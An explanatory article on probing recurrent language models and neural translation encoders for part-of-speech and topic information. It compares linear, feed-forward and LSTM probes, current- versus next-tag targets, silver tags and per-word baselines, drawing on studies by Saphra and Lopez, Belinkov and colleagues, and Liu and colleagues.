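# Probing recurrent language models for part of speech and document topic

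## Recurrent language models, word tags and probes

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word of a text from the words before it. It is trained on plain text, without a grammar, dictionary or subject index. Still, after the words "these cats", the network will predict better if it can tell that a verb may follow, and over a whole article it will predict better if it keeps track of the topic, such as pets. Since about 2015, researchers have looked for this information inside trained networks using taggers, which are small models that label each word. Part-of-speech tags (noun, verb, determiner and so on) stand in for syntax, and the identity of the Wikipedia article that a word came from stands in for topic.

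### The language model

A language model gives a probability to a text by multiplying the probabilities of its words, each conditional on the words before it:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability it assigns to the word that actually came next. Most of the early experiments used LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM is a recurrent network, meaning it reads one word at a time and carries a memory forward from each word to the next. Transformers, which process the words of a passage in parallel, have since replaced LSTMs in large language models. The LSTM results are now of historical interest, but much of the method carried over to transformers.

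Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, describe a conventional two-layer LSTM language model in four lines:

$$h^e_t=\text{embedding}(x_t)$$
$$h^1_t,\,c^1_t=\text{LSTM}_1(h^e_t,\,h^1_{t-1},\,c^1_{t-1})$$
$$h^2_t,\,c^2_t=\text{LSTM}_2(h^1_t,\,h^2_{t-1},\,c^2_{t-1})$$
$$\hat{x}_{t+1}\sim\text{softmax}(h^2_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the word at position $t$. The embedding $h^e_t$ is a vector that the network looks up in a table with one row for every word in its vocabulary. The first LSTM layer combines this vector with its own hidden state $h^1_{t-1}$ and cell state $c^1_{t-1}$ from the previous step, and produces a new hidden state and cell state. The second layer does the same, with the first layer's hidden state as its input. The softmax turns $h^2_t $ into one score per vocabulary word and rescales the scores into probabilities, and the sign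 $\sim$ means that the predicted word $\hat{x}_{t+1}$ is drawn from that distribution. Saphra and Lopez used a vocabulary of about 20,000 words, so the network computes about 20,000 probabilities at every position.

The cell state is the network's longer memory, and gates control it. Mueller (2026), in *Neural Sequence Modeling*, defines a gate as a "learned mechanism for filtering or transmitting information". In practice, a gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1 that multiplies another vector entry by entry. The layer computes it at each word from the current input and the previous hidden state. An LSTM layer has three gates. The forget gate sets how much of each entry of the old cell state the layer keeps, the input gate sets how much new content it adds, and the output gate sets how much of the result appears in the hidden state. Wollowski (2024), in *Long-short Term Memory NN*,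 illustrates the benefit with the sentence "The flights the airline was cancelling were full." The verb "was" agrees with the word just before it, but "were" agrees with "flights", five words back. A forget gate that stays near 1 for the right entries lets the cell state keep the plural while the network reads the singular "airline".

The embedding $h^e_t$ depends only on the word $x_t$, whereas $h^1_t$ depends on every word from $x_1$ to $x_t$. "Report", for example, has the same embedding as a noun and as a verb, so only the recurrent layers can distinguish the two uses, and only from the words to the left. The top layer differs again because its output is used to predict the next word, $x_{t+1}$. *Language Models Learn POS First* (Saphra and Lopez, 2018), a three-page companion paper, strengthens this link to the next word by using the same weights for the embedding table and the softmax.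 A candidate word's score then depends on how well $h^2_t$ lines up with that word's embedding, and training moves $h^2_t$ towards the embeddings of likely next words.

### Labelling a sentence

A tagger reads a sentence and outputs a label for each word. Saphra and Lopez illustrate the labels with a sentence from an article on pets:

| | These | cats | live | in | that | house |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
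| Coarse part of speech | DET | NOUN | VERB | ADP | DET | NOUN |
| Fine part of speech | DT | NNS | VBP | IN | DT | NN |
| Topic label | pets | pets | pets | pets | pets | pets |

The coarse tags come from Universal Dependencies, a scheme meant to work across languages. DET marks a determiner and ADP an adposition, which in English is usually a preposition. The fine tags come from the Penn Treebank, an annotated corpus of English, and they distinguish the plural noun "cats" (NNS) from the singular "house" (NN). The topic label belongs to the whole article, so every word in the article has the same one, including "in" and "that".

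A tagger can predict the part of speech of the word just read or of the next word. After "cats", for example, the current tag is NOUN and the next tag might be VERB. The next tag is much harder to predict because English allows many continuations. A single-layer LSTM that Saphra and Lopez trained on Wikipedia text got 93 percent of the current coarse tags right and 50 percent of the next ones. Predicting the next tag is also closer to what a language model computes. Most probing studies nonetheless use the current tag, but not all do, so two reports on "part of speech in layer two" may concern different words. For topic labels the choice hardly matters, because the next word nearly always belongs to the same article.

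### Two experimental designs

A probe, also called a diagnostic classifier, is a classifier whose only input is the language model's hidden states. The researcher trains the language model, freezes its weights, and runs it over a text with known tags. The probe then learns to predict each word's tag from its hidden state, and the result is the probe's accuracy on new text. In the notation of *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a model $f$ produces a representation $f_l(x)$ of the input $x$ at layer $l$, and the probe is a function $g: f_l(x)\mapsto\hat{z}$, where $\hat{z}$ is the prediction of the property of interest, $z$.

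A separately trained tagger reads the words themselves and never sees the language model's hidden states. The single-layer LSTM taggers in both papers by Saphra and Lopez are of this kind. Each has an embedding table and a recurrent layer of its own, which the primes in these equations mark:

$$h^{e\prime}_t=\text{embedding}'(x_t)$$
$$h^{1\prime}_t,\,c^{1\prime}_t=\text{LSTM}'(h^{e\prime}_t,\,h^{1\prime}_{t-1},\,c^{1\prime}_{t-1})$$
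$$\hat{y}_{t+1}\sim\text{softmax}'(h^{1\prime}_t)$$

The tagger's output $\hat{y}_{t+1}$ is a prediction of the next tag, whereas the language model predicts the next word. After training the tagger, the researchers run both networks over the same text and compare the tagger's hidden states $h^{1\prime}_t$ with the language model's using SVCCA, which measures how closely two sets of hidden states agree up to a linear map. The result is a correlation between 0 and 1. It does not depend directly on the tagger's accuracy, and the comparison text needs no tags. Saphra and Lopez reason that if a language model's representation encodes a category, it should resemble the representation in a network that learned to predict exactly that category.

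A probe takes a model's hidden states as input, while a separately trained tagger takes words. The two are easy to confuse because they can have the same architecture. In *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017) trained probes on a frozen translation model and noted that a probe could be an LSTM running over the model's outputs. They chose a feed-forward network with one hidden layer because they wanted to assess the model's representations. Saphra and Lopez used a single LSTM layer for their separately trained tagger because it tagged topics more accurately than two layers did on their limited labelled data. They also trained feed-forward probes, modelled on those of Belinkov and colleagues, for comparison.

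In *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models* (2019), Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues trained networks directly on tagging and used them as a "skyline", an estimate of the best score one could hope for. To make the comparison fairer, they also froze those networks and trained a linear probe on their hidden states, as they had done with the translation model. In both cases they compared accuracies rather than the hidden states themselves.

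### Four meanings of "encode"

Researchers who write that a layer "encodes part of speech" may mean any of four things, and the two designs are more relevant to some of these meanings than to others.

- The information is present: some function, however complicated, can recover the tag from the hidden state better than a guess made without it. Suppose that each word in the vocabulary receives a random vector as its embedding. The vector still identifies the word, and "house" is nearly always a noun, so a table that has learned nothing contains most of the tags in this sense.
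- The information is easy to extract: a simple classifier finds it from a moderate number of labelled examples. If the embeddings of nouns all lie in one region of the space, a linear classifier can fence them off and will also get right a noun that it never saw in training. With random vectors it would have to learn the nouns one by one.
- The layer is organized like a tagger's: its hidden states change from word to word in step with those of a network trained to tag. Two networks might each devote a direction of their space to the contrast between nouns and verbs. SVCCA would find the agreement even if one network kept the contrast in a single cell and the other spread it over two hundred.
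- The model uses the information: altering it alters the words that the model predicts. Belinkov describes an experiment of 2018 in which Giulianelli and colleagues changed a language model's hidden states with the help of a probe for grammatical number, after which the model did better on sentences built to test agreement between subject and verb.

A model can only use information that its hidden states carry, but they may also carry information that it doesn't use. Saphra and Lopez cite work on translation systems in which a probe could often recover a verb's tense even though the system produced the wrong one. Information can also be present but hard for a probe to extract. If a feed-forward probe fails on the embedding layer and succeeds on the first recurrent layer, the tag may depend on context, or, as Saphra and Lopez point out, the embedding may hold the tag in a form that a feed-forward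 probe cannot decode but a recurrent layer can, using its memory of the preceding words. This is part of their case for comparing recurrent layers with recurrent layers and embeddings with embeddings. It is a fair reason not to read too much into a probe's failure, though their own measure has a similar gap, because a layer could carry every tag in an arrangement quite unlike the tagger's.

### The early studies

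The first probes, in 2015, worked on word embeddings without sentence context. In *What's in an Embedding?*, Köhn (2015) trained linear classifiers on the embeddings of single words in seven languages, including Basque, Hungarian and Polish, and compared six ways of making the embeddings. The classifiers predicted a word's part of speech, the part of speech of the word that governs it, and features such as gender, case and tense. They did especially well on part of speech, scoring 94.4 percent with a popular embedding method called skip-gram. Köhn compared this with a lower reference point, the score from always choosing the most common class, and an upper one, the score from giving each word its own most frequent tag, which is roughly the best possible from the word alone. Because a recurrent layer also has context, the upper reference point serves as a baseline that it should exceed.

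In *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, published the same year, Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015) trained logistic regressions to predict attributes of countries and cities from the vectors of their names. The regressions had about 30 percent less error than a simple baseline. They predicted international calling codes well, but did worse than the baseline on the numeric country codes of the ISO standard. Calling codes follow geography (those that begin with 2 are in Africa), whereas ISO codes run roughly in alphabetical order. The regressions were therefore probably using location to predict calling codes, which is a useful warning for later probing work.

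Shi, Padhi and Knight applied probing to recurrent networks in 2016 to find out how much syntax the hidden states of a neural translation model capture. Older translation systems had explicit syntactic components, but the neural ones had none. A year later, Belinkov and colleagues probed LSTM translation models for several language pairs. Hidden states from the first recurrent layer gave better part-of-speech accuracy than word vectors did, as one would expect if context helps. The second layer gave lower accuracy than the first, even though adding it improved the translations. They also trained a network to copy Arabic sentences instead of translating them. It copied almost perfectly, but its hidden states were worse for tagging than those of the translation models, which suggests that how useful hidden states are for tagging depends on the training task, not just on how well the network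 performs it.

The name "diagnostic classifier" comes from work on arithmetic. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, trained small recurrent networks to process expressions such as "( ten minus ( five plus three ) )" word by word and output the answer. The networks were gated recurrent units, a relative of the LSTM with two gates. One way to solve the task is to finish each bracket separately and store the subtotals. Another is to keep a single running total and track whether to add or subtract. The two strategies require the network to store different values at each step, so the researchers could compute the values for each strategy and train classifiers to look for them. The results fitted the running total better. This method worked because the intermediate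 values in arithmetic are exact. Nobody has such a list of correct values for English, and part-of-speech tags are a much looser guide to what a network needs to predict a word.

By 2018 several groups had found part of speech in lower layers and more contextual categories in higher ones, and other research had suggested that lower layers settle first during training. Saphra and Lopez therefore expected language models to learn part of speech early and broader categories later. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019), Baroni, Desbordes and colleagues examined single cells. They found cells that track grammatical number, partly controlled by other cells that track syntactic structure, and concluded that LSTMs carry out genuinely syntactic processing to some extent.

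## Training a tagger on a frozen layer

To probe a language model for part of speech, a researcher needs a trained model and a text in which every word has a tag. The work goes in this order:

1. Freeze the model's weights and run the model over the tagged text.
2. At each word, save the vector that each layer produces.
3. Choose a layer, pair its vectors with the tags, and train a classifier to predict the tag from the vector.
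4. Run the classifier on vectors from text that it did not see in training, and count how often it picks the right tag.
5. Train and test a new classifier in the same way for each of the other layers.

Step 3 trains only the classifier, so if two layers get different scores with the same text, tags and kind of classifier, the difference comes from the vectors, apart from some chance variation in training. Saving the vectors also means the language model runs over the text only once, however many passes the classifier needs. The files are large but manageable. The Wikipedia text on which Saphra and Lopez trained their taggers has 665,000 words, so at 650 numbers per vector and four bytes per number, one layer's vectors would take about 1.7 gigabytes.

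The procedure takes much more computation when used to study how a model changes during training, because every checkpoint has its own hidden states and needs its own probes. Saphra and Lopez probed their language model's embedding layer and two recurrent layers after each of 50 passes through its training text. This required 150 probes for each property, and the experiments ran for days. Most studies probe only the finished model, a limitation that Saphra set out to overcome in *Training Dynamics of Neural Language Models* (2021).

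### Translation encoders as a worked case

The 2017 study by Belinkov and colleagues is a good example of the procedure, although it probes translation models instead of language models. A neural translation system has an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation one word at a time. At each step the decoder uses attention, which takes a weighted average of the encoder's vectors and gives the most weight to the source words relevant to the next word of the translation. Belinkov and colleagues built both parts as two-layer LSTMs with 500 units per layer and trained them on transcripts of TED talks. They then froze the encoder and saved its vectors.

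They had two sources of tags. For Arabic and German they used treebanks, collections of text that linguists have annotated by hand, with about half a million training words for Arabic and about 900,000 for German. They also ran existing automatic taggers over the TED talks in Arabic, German, French and Czech, which gave between 2 and 5.2 million training words per language. The probe's hidden layer usually had 500 units. At each training step they randomly switched off half of these units (dropout, a precaution against overfitting), and they stopped training when the probe had not improved on separate development text for five passes.

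The table gives the probe's accuracy in percent on the automatic tags, for encoders that translate into English.

| Source language | Word vectors | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 91.1 | 93.6 | 93.5 |
| French | 92.1 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| Czech | 76.3 | 77.0 | 75.7 |

The Czech scores are much lower partly because the Czech tagset has 368 tags, against 54 for German and 33 for French. In German, the probe makes a little over a quarter fewer errors on the first recurrent layer than on word vectors. The drop in score from the first layer to the second is less certain. In German it is only a tenth of a point, or about 25 words in a test text of 25,000. The Czech drop of 1.3 points is more convincing.

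The word vectors in this table come from a lookup table, so a word not seen in the translation model's training has no vector. Belinkov and colleagues also trained models that build each word's vector from its letters. This raised accuracy on Arabic from 89.6 to 95.4 percent in the Arabic-English system. In the Arabic-Hebrew system, accuracy rose by 14.3 points over all words and by 37.6 points on words not seen in training. Arabic attaches the definite article "Al-" to the front of the noun, and probes on lookup vectors often tagged definite nouns as indefinite, but probes on letter-based vectors hardly ever did. The first layer of the letter-based models was again more accurate than the second in German and French. Belinkov and colleagues write that the first layer always did better, but their published table has the second layer ahead for Czech, 80.6 to 79.1. The two Czech numbers may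 be swapped, since 79.1 also appears in their main results, where the German and French figures come from the second layer.

The choice of tags affected the scores too. On the hand-annotated Arabic text, the probe on lookup vectors got 80.3 percent, nine points less than on the automatic tags, while the probe on letter-based vectors lost less than two points. Most of the nine-point drop probably came from unfamiliar words, because the treebank is a different kind of text from the talks on which the translation model learned its vocabulary. Automatic tags may also be easier to imitate. The probe on letter-based vectors got 93.7 percent on the hand-annotated text, compared with 95.1 percent for a tagger built specially for Arabic, which is a high score for vectors from a model that was not trained to tag.

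Two further comparisons suggest that a layer's vectors hold the information that the rest of the network uses. When Belinkov and colleagues removed attention from the Arabic-English system, accuracy on the encoder's vectors fell from 89.6 to 74.1 percent. Without attention, the decoder no longer reads the vector for each source word, so training does less to keep each vector informative about its own word. In the English-Arabic system, accuracy on the decoder's vectors fell by only about one point. They also repeated the copying experiment with German. Accuracy on the encoder's vectors was 93.5 percent when the system translated German into English, 92.7 when it translated into Arabic, and 89.3 when it copied the German sentence. The last score is lower than the 91.1 percent that the German-English system's word vectors gave without any recurrent layer.

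### Three kinds of probe

The classifier in step 3 can take several forms. Let $h_t$ be the frozen vector at word $t$, and let $p_t$ be the list of probabilities, one per tag, that the probe assigns to that word. A linear probe computes

$$p_t=\text{softmax}(W h_t+b)$$

The matrix $W$ has one row for each tag. The probe multiplies the vector entry by entry with each row, adds up the products, and adds a constant from $b$, and the tag with the highest total wins. A probe with one hidden layer first transforms the vector:

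$$p_t=\text{softmax}(W_2\,\text{ReLU}(W_1 h_t+b_1)+b_2)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which lets the probe draw curved or broken boundaries between the tags where the linear probe can only draw flat ones. An LSTM probe has a hidden state $s_t$ and a cell state $c_t$ of its own, which it carries from word to word:

$$s_t,\,c_t=\text{LSTM}(h_t,\,s_{t-1},\,c_{t-1})$$
$$p_t=\text{softmax}(W s_t+b)$$

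Training is the same for all three. It adjusts the probe's weights to reduce the cross-entropy $-\sum_t \log p_t(z_t)$, where $z_t$ is the correct tag and $p_t(z_t)$ is the probability the probe gives it. A correct tag adds most to this loss when its probability is very low.

The three probes differ greatly in size. Suppose the frozen layer has 650 units, the probe's hidden layer or LSTM also has 650, and there are 17 tags.

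| Probe | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 17 × 650 + 17 | 11,067 |
| One hidden layer | (650 × 650 + 650) + 11,067 | 434,217 |
| LSTM | 4 × (650 × 650 + 650 × 650 + 650) + 11,067 | 3,393,667 |

The factor of four in the last row covers the three gates and the new content for the cell state, each of which needs separate weights for the input and the probe's previous state. With 665,000 training words, the linear probe has about 60 words per parameter, whereas the LSTM probe has about five parameters per word. A large probe can memorize many word types, which is what control tasks measure. Some researchers nevertheless argue that only the strongest probe shows how much information is present.

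The linear probe and the probe with one hidden layer often rank layers similarly. Belinkov and colleagues also tried a linear classifier and saw similar trends at lower scores, and Belinkov mentions a few other studies in which simple and complex probes ranked representations in the same order. These probes base each decision on a single vector, whereas the LSTM probe reads a sequence of vectors, so its score measures something different.

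### Context supplied by the probe

The word "report" is a noun in "The report was late" and a verb in "They report losses". Its embedding $h^e$ is the same in both, so a linear probe computes the same $W h^e+b$ and must choose the same tag. Adding a hidden layer to the probe doesn't help, because its input is still the same in both sentences. If "report" occurs 100 times in the test text, 70 as a noun and 30 as a verb, no probe on $h^e$ can tag more than 70 of them correctly.

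An LSTM probe on the same embeddings can get all 100 right. When it reaches "report", its state already contains information about "the" in the first sentence and "they" in the second. The probe can learn from the training tags alone that a noun is likely after "the". The score for the embedding layer goes up even though the embedding of "report" is no more informative, and a reader of the results would credit the layer with context that the probe supplied.

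Belinkov describes training a probe as estimating the mutual information between a tag and a representation, which is how much knowing the vector reduces uncertainty about the tag. A linear probe or one with a hidden layer estimates $I(z_t;h_t)$. An LSTM probe estimates $I(z_t;h_1,\dots,h_t)$, which is never smaller than $I(z_t;h_t)$ and is usually much larger on an embedding layer.

An LSTM probe on the embedding layer is nearly the same network as the tagger that Saphra and Lopez trained separately. The only difference is that the probe uses the language model's frozen embedding table, whereas the tagger learns its own. The tagger gets 93 percent of current coarse tags right, so the probe should come close to that, and it would probably do well even with a table of random vectors.

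The problem is subtler on a recurrent layer, where the hidden state $h^1_t$ already depends on every word up to $t$. A probe that reads from left to right adds no new words, but it can recover information that the layer has since dropped. For example, the language model's forget gates may have erased the plural subject of a sentence by the time the verb arrives, but the probe's own gates may have kept it from an earlier hidden state. A bidirectional LSTM probe, which reads the text in both directions, also adds the words to the right of $t$, which a left-to-right language model has not yet processed. In all of these cases, the differences between layers shrink, and these differences are often what the study is meant to measure.

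### Linear, multilayer and recurrent probes compared

In *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019) used this property of LSTM probes to find out why probes fail. One of the models they studied was ELMo, which joins the hidden states of two LSTM language models, one reading left to right and the other right to left. They trained linear probes on it for seventeen tasks, including predicting the fine-grained part-of-speech tags of the Penn Treebank.

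| Representation | Linear probe, percent of tags correct |
|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors | 90.49 |
| ELMo, layer 0 (no context) | 93.31 |
| ELMo, first LSTM layer | 97.26 |
| ELMo, second LSTM layer | 96.45 |

GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, gives a word the same vector in every sentence. ELMo's layer 0 does too, but it builds its vectors from letters, which may explain part of its lead over GloVe, given what Belinkov and colleagues found for Arabic. The error rate falls from 6.7 percent at layer 0 to 2.7 percent at the first LSTM layer. Because the probe is linear and sees one vector at a time, this improvement must come from context that ELMo added to the vector. An LSTM probe would not support that conclusion, because it could have used the surrounding words to tag "report" correctly from layer 0.

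The best linear score is also close to the 97.96 percent of the best dedicated tagger at the time, so there was little left to explain for part of speech. On other tasks the linear probe did badly. Liu and colleagues suggested that the vector might lack the information, or that a linear probe might be too weak to extract it. To find out which, they trained two stronger probes on ELMo. One had a hidden layer of 1,024 units, and the other put an LSTM of 200 units before the linear output. An LSTM unit needs more weights than a hidden unit, so at these sizes the two probes had nearly the same number of parameters, with slightly fewer in the LSTM. Any large advantage of the LSTM should therefore come from reading other words rather than from its size. To estimate the upper limit, they also trained a much larger network, with two bidirectional LSTM layers of 512 units followed by a hidden layer.

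| Task | Linear | Hidden layer | LSTM | Large network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding words that contain a grammatical error | 29.37 | 47.45 | 48.90 | 48.34 |
| Naming the phrase three levels above a word | 67.50 | 78.80 | 84.96 | 90.38 |

In the error task, the hidden layer adds 18 points and the LSTM only about 1.5 more. Liu and colleagues concluded that ELMo's vectors hold the information but the linear probe lacked the capacity to extract it. They saw the same pattern in recognizing names of people, places and organizations. In the phrase task, the probe predicts the great-grandparent of a word in the sentence's syntactic tree, for example a verb phrase that contains a prepositional phrase that contains the noun phrase around the word. Here the LSTM beats the hidden layer by more than six points, and the large network gains another five. They found an even stronger effect in a coordination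 task, where the probe marks the parts that a word such as "and" joins. They interpreted these results to mean that ELMo's vectors do not capture this information and that the LSTM probes learned to derive it from the surrounding vectors.

The argument is convincing about the contrast between the tasks but slightly overstates what is absent from the single vector. On the phrase task, the hidden layer still gained 11 points over the linear probe, so the vector held some of the information, and a larger hidden layer might have recovered more. The comparison also leaves out part of speech, because Liu and colleagues chose tasks on which the linear probe fell well short or which need very specific syntax. For part of speech, context from the probe would matter most on layers without context, but they tested those layers only with linear probes.

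### Current tag or next tag

In step 3, the researcher can pair the vector $h_t$ with either the current tag or the next one. The code for the two versions may differ by a single index, but their scores can differ greatly. The table gives the accuracy of Saphra and Lopez's separately trained taggers for both versions. The last column gives the accuracy of taggers they trained on randomly shuffled labels, as a low baseline.

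| Label | Current, percent | Next, percent | Shuffled labels, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech (17 tags) | 93 | 50 | 21 |
| Fine part of speech (36 tags) | 95 | 51 | 14 |
| Topic (100 articles) | 37 | 36 | 5 |

Even a perfect tagger would get many of the next tags wrong. Suppose that after the opening words of some sentence, the next word is a noun half of the time, an adjective 30 percent of the time and something else otherwise. Even with these exact proportions, a tagger can do no better than guess "noun", which is right half of the time. The highest accuracy any tagger can reach on next tags is the probability of the most likely tag, averaged over all positions in the text. Nobody knows that number for English, but it is far below 100 percent, so a score of 50 percent doesn't mean that the tagger has learned only half of what it could.

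Saphra and Lopez also report perplexity, which suits predicting the next tag better because it reflects the whole set of probabilities. A perplexity of 4 means roughly that the tagger is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tags. With the 17 coarse tags, perplexity is 1.2 for the current word and 4.3 for the next.

For topic, the current and next labels are nearly always the same, and the one-point difference is small enough that it could come from training two separate networks. Accuracy is low on both because a stretch of text often has too few distinctive words to identify one article out of a hundred.

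Saphra and Lopez argue that for a language model, the next tag is the right target, since the hidden state at $t$ is there to predict the word at $t+1$. A short calculation supports them. The probability that the next tag is $k$ follows from the probabilities of the next words:

$$P(y_{t+1}=k\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)=\sum_{w}P(x_{t+1}=w\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)\;P(y_{t+1}=k\mid x_1,\dots,x_t,\,x_{t+1}=w)$$

If every word had only one possible tag, the last factor would be 1 or 0, and the probability of a verb after "these cats" would be the sum of the probabilities of all the verbs in the vocabulary. The language model computes those probabilities from its top hidden state, so a model that predicts words well has most of the information needed to predict the next word's tag well. This argument doesn't apply to the current word's tag, which the top layer needs only so far as it helps predict what comes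 next.

The evidence from translation decoders seems at first to contradict this. A decoder also predicts its next word from its hidden state, and Belinkov and colleagues probed decoder states for both tags.

| Translation | Current tag, percent | Next tag, percent |
|---|---|---|
| English to German | 94.3 | 53.6 |
| English to Czech | 71.9 | 36.3 |
| German to English | 93.3 | 53.3 |
| French to English | 94.4 | 54.1 |

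Their results show that the current tag is much easier to extract from the decoder's states than the next tag, but not that the next tag is missing. They went too far in concluding that the state cannot be used to predict the next tag, that it mostly describes the word just read, and that the next word is predicted mostly in the softmax. On English text, a network that Saphra and Lopez trained specifically to predict the next fine tag got 51 percent, so the probe's 53 or 54 percent is hardly a failure. The comparison is rough, because the texts differ and because the decoder also has access to the source sentence, which often reveals what kind of word must come next. A probe that could extract all of the decoder's information about the next word should do better than 54 percent.

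A state built for prediction unsurprisingly also holds the current tag, since a determiner, for example, is one of the best clues that a noun or adjective follows. The layer also takes the hidden state as input at the next step, so the state has to carry whatever the layer will need for later words.

The balance between the two seems to shift from layer to layer. Liu and colleagues froze each ELMo layer and trained a new softmax on it to predict the neighbouring words, using 6.2 million words of news text. Higher LSTM layers gave better predictions. In the version of ELMo with four LSTM layers, however, the accuracy of linear probes for the current tag fell from 97.31 percent on the first layer to 97.09, 96.82 and 96.44 on the next three. Liu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off in vectors of fixed size, in which the upper layers specialize in predicting words at the expense of more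 general information. If so, a drop in current-tag accuracy near the top of a language model may mean that the layer specializes in predicting the next word, and the accuracy of a probe for the next tag could rise over the same layers.

The current tag became the usual target partly through work on translation encoders. It fits them well because an encoder has the whole source sentence and does not have to predict its next word. It also fits the embedding layer of a language model, which represents only the word just read. The next tag is closer to what the top layer of a language model is trained to predict, but the score should be compared with what a good next-tag predictor can reach, not with the 93 percent possible on the current tag.

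## Part of speech as a stand-in for syntax

Researchers often treat a high part-of-speech score as evidence that a language model has learned syntax. The reasoning has three steps:

1. Part-of-speech tags are part of syntax.
2. Tagging words correctly in context requires knowledge of syntax.
3. If a simple probe can tag well from a layer's hidden states, the layer therefore holds knowledge of syntax.

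Part-of-speech tags belong to syntax, with some exceptions. But a lookup table that ignores context tags about 92 percent of English words correctly, and a tagger can get most of the rest right from the neighbouring words. Tags also omit much of what linguists mean by syntax, such as which phrase modifies which.

### Two tagsets

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, defines parts of speech by a word's grammatical relations to its neighbours and the affixes it takes, not by its meaning. English nouns, for example, can follow a determiner and take a possessive ending. A tag is therefore a clue to the structure around a word. But assigning some tags requires hardly any knowledge of syntax, because punctuation marks have their own tag and "the" is always a determiner.

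The universal tagset has 17 tags: six for open classes such as nouns and verbs, eight for closed classes such as prepositions and pronouns, and three for punctuation, symbols and anything else. The Penn Treebank has 36 core tags, many of which record word endings. For instance, it has six tags for verb forms, where the universal set has VERB and AUX (auxiliary).

The smaller universal set makes some distinctions that the Penn set does not. The Penn tag for "after" is IN in both "after lunch" and "after they ate lunch", while the universal tag is ADP for the preposition in the first and SCONJ for the conjunction that introduces a clause in the second. This distinction is more syntactic than the one between "cat" and "cats". A probe for the 36 Penn tags may therefore test more morphology than a probe for the 17 universal tags, but not necessarily more syntax.

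Saphra and Lopez used the universal tags on Wikipedia text and the Penn tags on the Groningen Meaning Bank, an annotated corpus of English. Their taggers did slightly better on the Penn tags, but this doesn't show that the larger tag set is easier, because the corpora contain different texts and their tags came from different sources.

### Tags produced by software

Saphra and Lopez describe the Penn tags in their corpus as human-annotated. They produced the universal tags automatically with spaCy, a software library for processing text. Researchers call such labels "silver", as opposed to "gold" labels from human annotators. If a tagger is right 97 percent of the time, which is typical on English treebanks, it mistags about 20,000 of the 665,000 words in Saphra and Lopez's training text. The error rate could be higher on Wikipedia if the tagger was trained on another kind of text.

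Random errors lower the scores of all layers by a similar amount. Systematic errors are more of a problem, because a probe scores higher when it repeats them, and a layer with better information than the software can score lower as a result.

Belinkov, Màrquez and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Layers of Representation in Neural Machine Translation*, ran into this problem with silver semantic tags, which distinguish "and" joining clauses from "and" joining shorter expressions. They printed the first three cases in which the label was the tag for shorter expressions and a probe on layer 1 predicted it but a probe on layer 4 did not. In two of them, "and" clearly joined clauses or sentences, so the layer 4 probe was right and the label was wrong. They also found an error that favoured layer 4. These examples are too few to estimate an error rate, but the layers in this study often differ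 by less than a percentage point, so a few percent of wrong labels could change their order.

### The per-word baseline

The per-word baseline is the upper reference point that Köhn used, each word's most frequent tag in the training text:

$$\hat z(w)=\arg\max_k\,\text{count}(w,k)$$

Here $\text{count}(w,k)$ is the number of times word $w$ has tag $k$. A word that never occurs in the training text gets the most common tag overall. Jurafsky and Martin put the accuracy of this baseline at about 92 percent on the Wall Street Journal articles of the Penn Treebank. The best taggers reach about 97 percent, and so do people. A probe that scores 94.5 percent is therefore only halfway between the baseline and the accuracy of the best taggers.

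The baseline does well even though ambiguous words are common. Only 14 percent of the distinct words in the Wall Street Journal text have more than one tag, but they account for 55 percent of the running text. "Back" has six tags, including adjective in "a back seat", noun in "in the back" and verb in "senators back the bill". Most ambiguous words have one tag that is much more common than the others, though. If the baseline gets all the unambiguous words right, its accuracy $x$ on the ambiguous words follows from

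$$0.45+0.55x=0.92$$

which gives about 85 percent. This is a rough figure, because it ignores words that are missing from the training text.

Suppose that "report" occurs ten times in a text of 10,000 words, seven times as a noun and three times as a verb. A layer that distinguishes the two uses perfectly gets only three more words right than the baseline, which raises overall accuracy by 0.03 percentage points. The contextual knowledge that the probe is supposed to detect therefore hardly affects the score.

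Belinkov and colleagues note that Shi and colleagues in 2016, and they themselves in 2017, used a much easier baseline, which always guessed the most common tag in the corpus. In their 2018 study they used the per-word baseline, a table of words that scored 91.95 percent. Probes on the four recurrent layers of their encoders, which read English from left to right, averaged between 91.7 and 92.0 percent, about the same as the baseline.

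The layer may hold more information than the table even if their overall accuracy is the same. Probes on the same encoders' word embeddings got only 87.9 percent, although an embedding identifies its word. A probe has to learn the table from the vectors, and related words have similar vectors. Saphra explains that this similarity can make a probe confuse "philosophy" with "philosophical". This may be why Zhang and Bowman found in 2018 that random word vectors could outscore trained representations. A recurrent layer may therefore do worse than the table on rare words and better on ambiguous words such as "report", yet have the same overall accuracy.

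The per-word baseline doesn't apply directly to predicting the next tag, because the next word is unknown. The closest equivalent predicts the tag that most often follows the current word, such as NOUN after "the".

### Scoring ambiguous words separately

A better test would divide the test words into three groups: those with one tag in the training text, those with several, and those that never occurred there. Accuracy on words with several tags is a better measure of what context contributes. In the Wall Street Journal example, a probe with 94 percent accuracy overall would have about 89 percent on ambiguous words if it tagged every unambiguous word correctly, compared with 85 percent for the baseline. Accuracy on new words shows whether the probe can generalize from similar words or, in a model that reads letters, from word endings.

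An even stricter test divides the ambiguous words by whether the correct tag is the word's usual one. The baseline gets 100 percent on the usual tags and zero on the others, for an average of 50. A probe that tags every "report" as a verb also averages 50 on that word. Only a probe with information about context can average more. The test needs a minimum frequency for rare tags, because otherwise a single annotation error would make a word count as ambiguous, and silver tags contain many errors.

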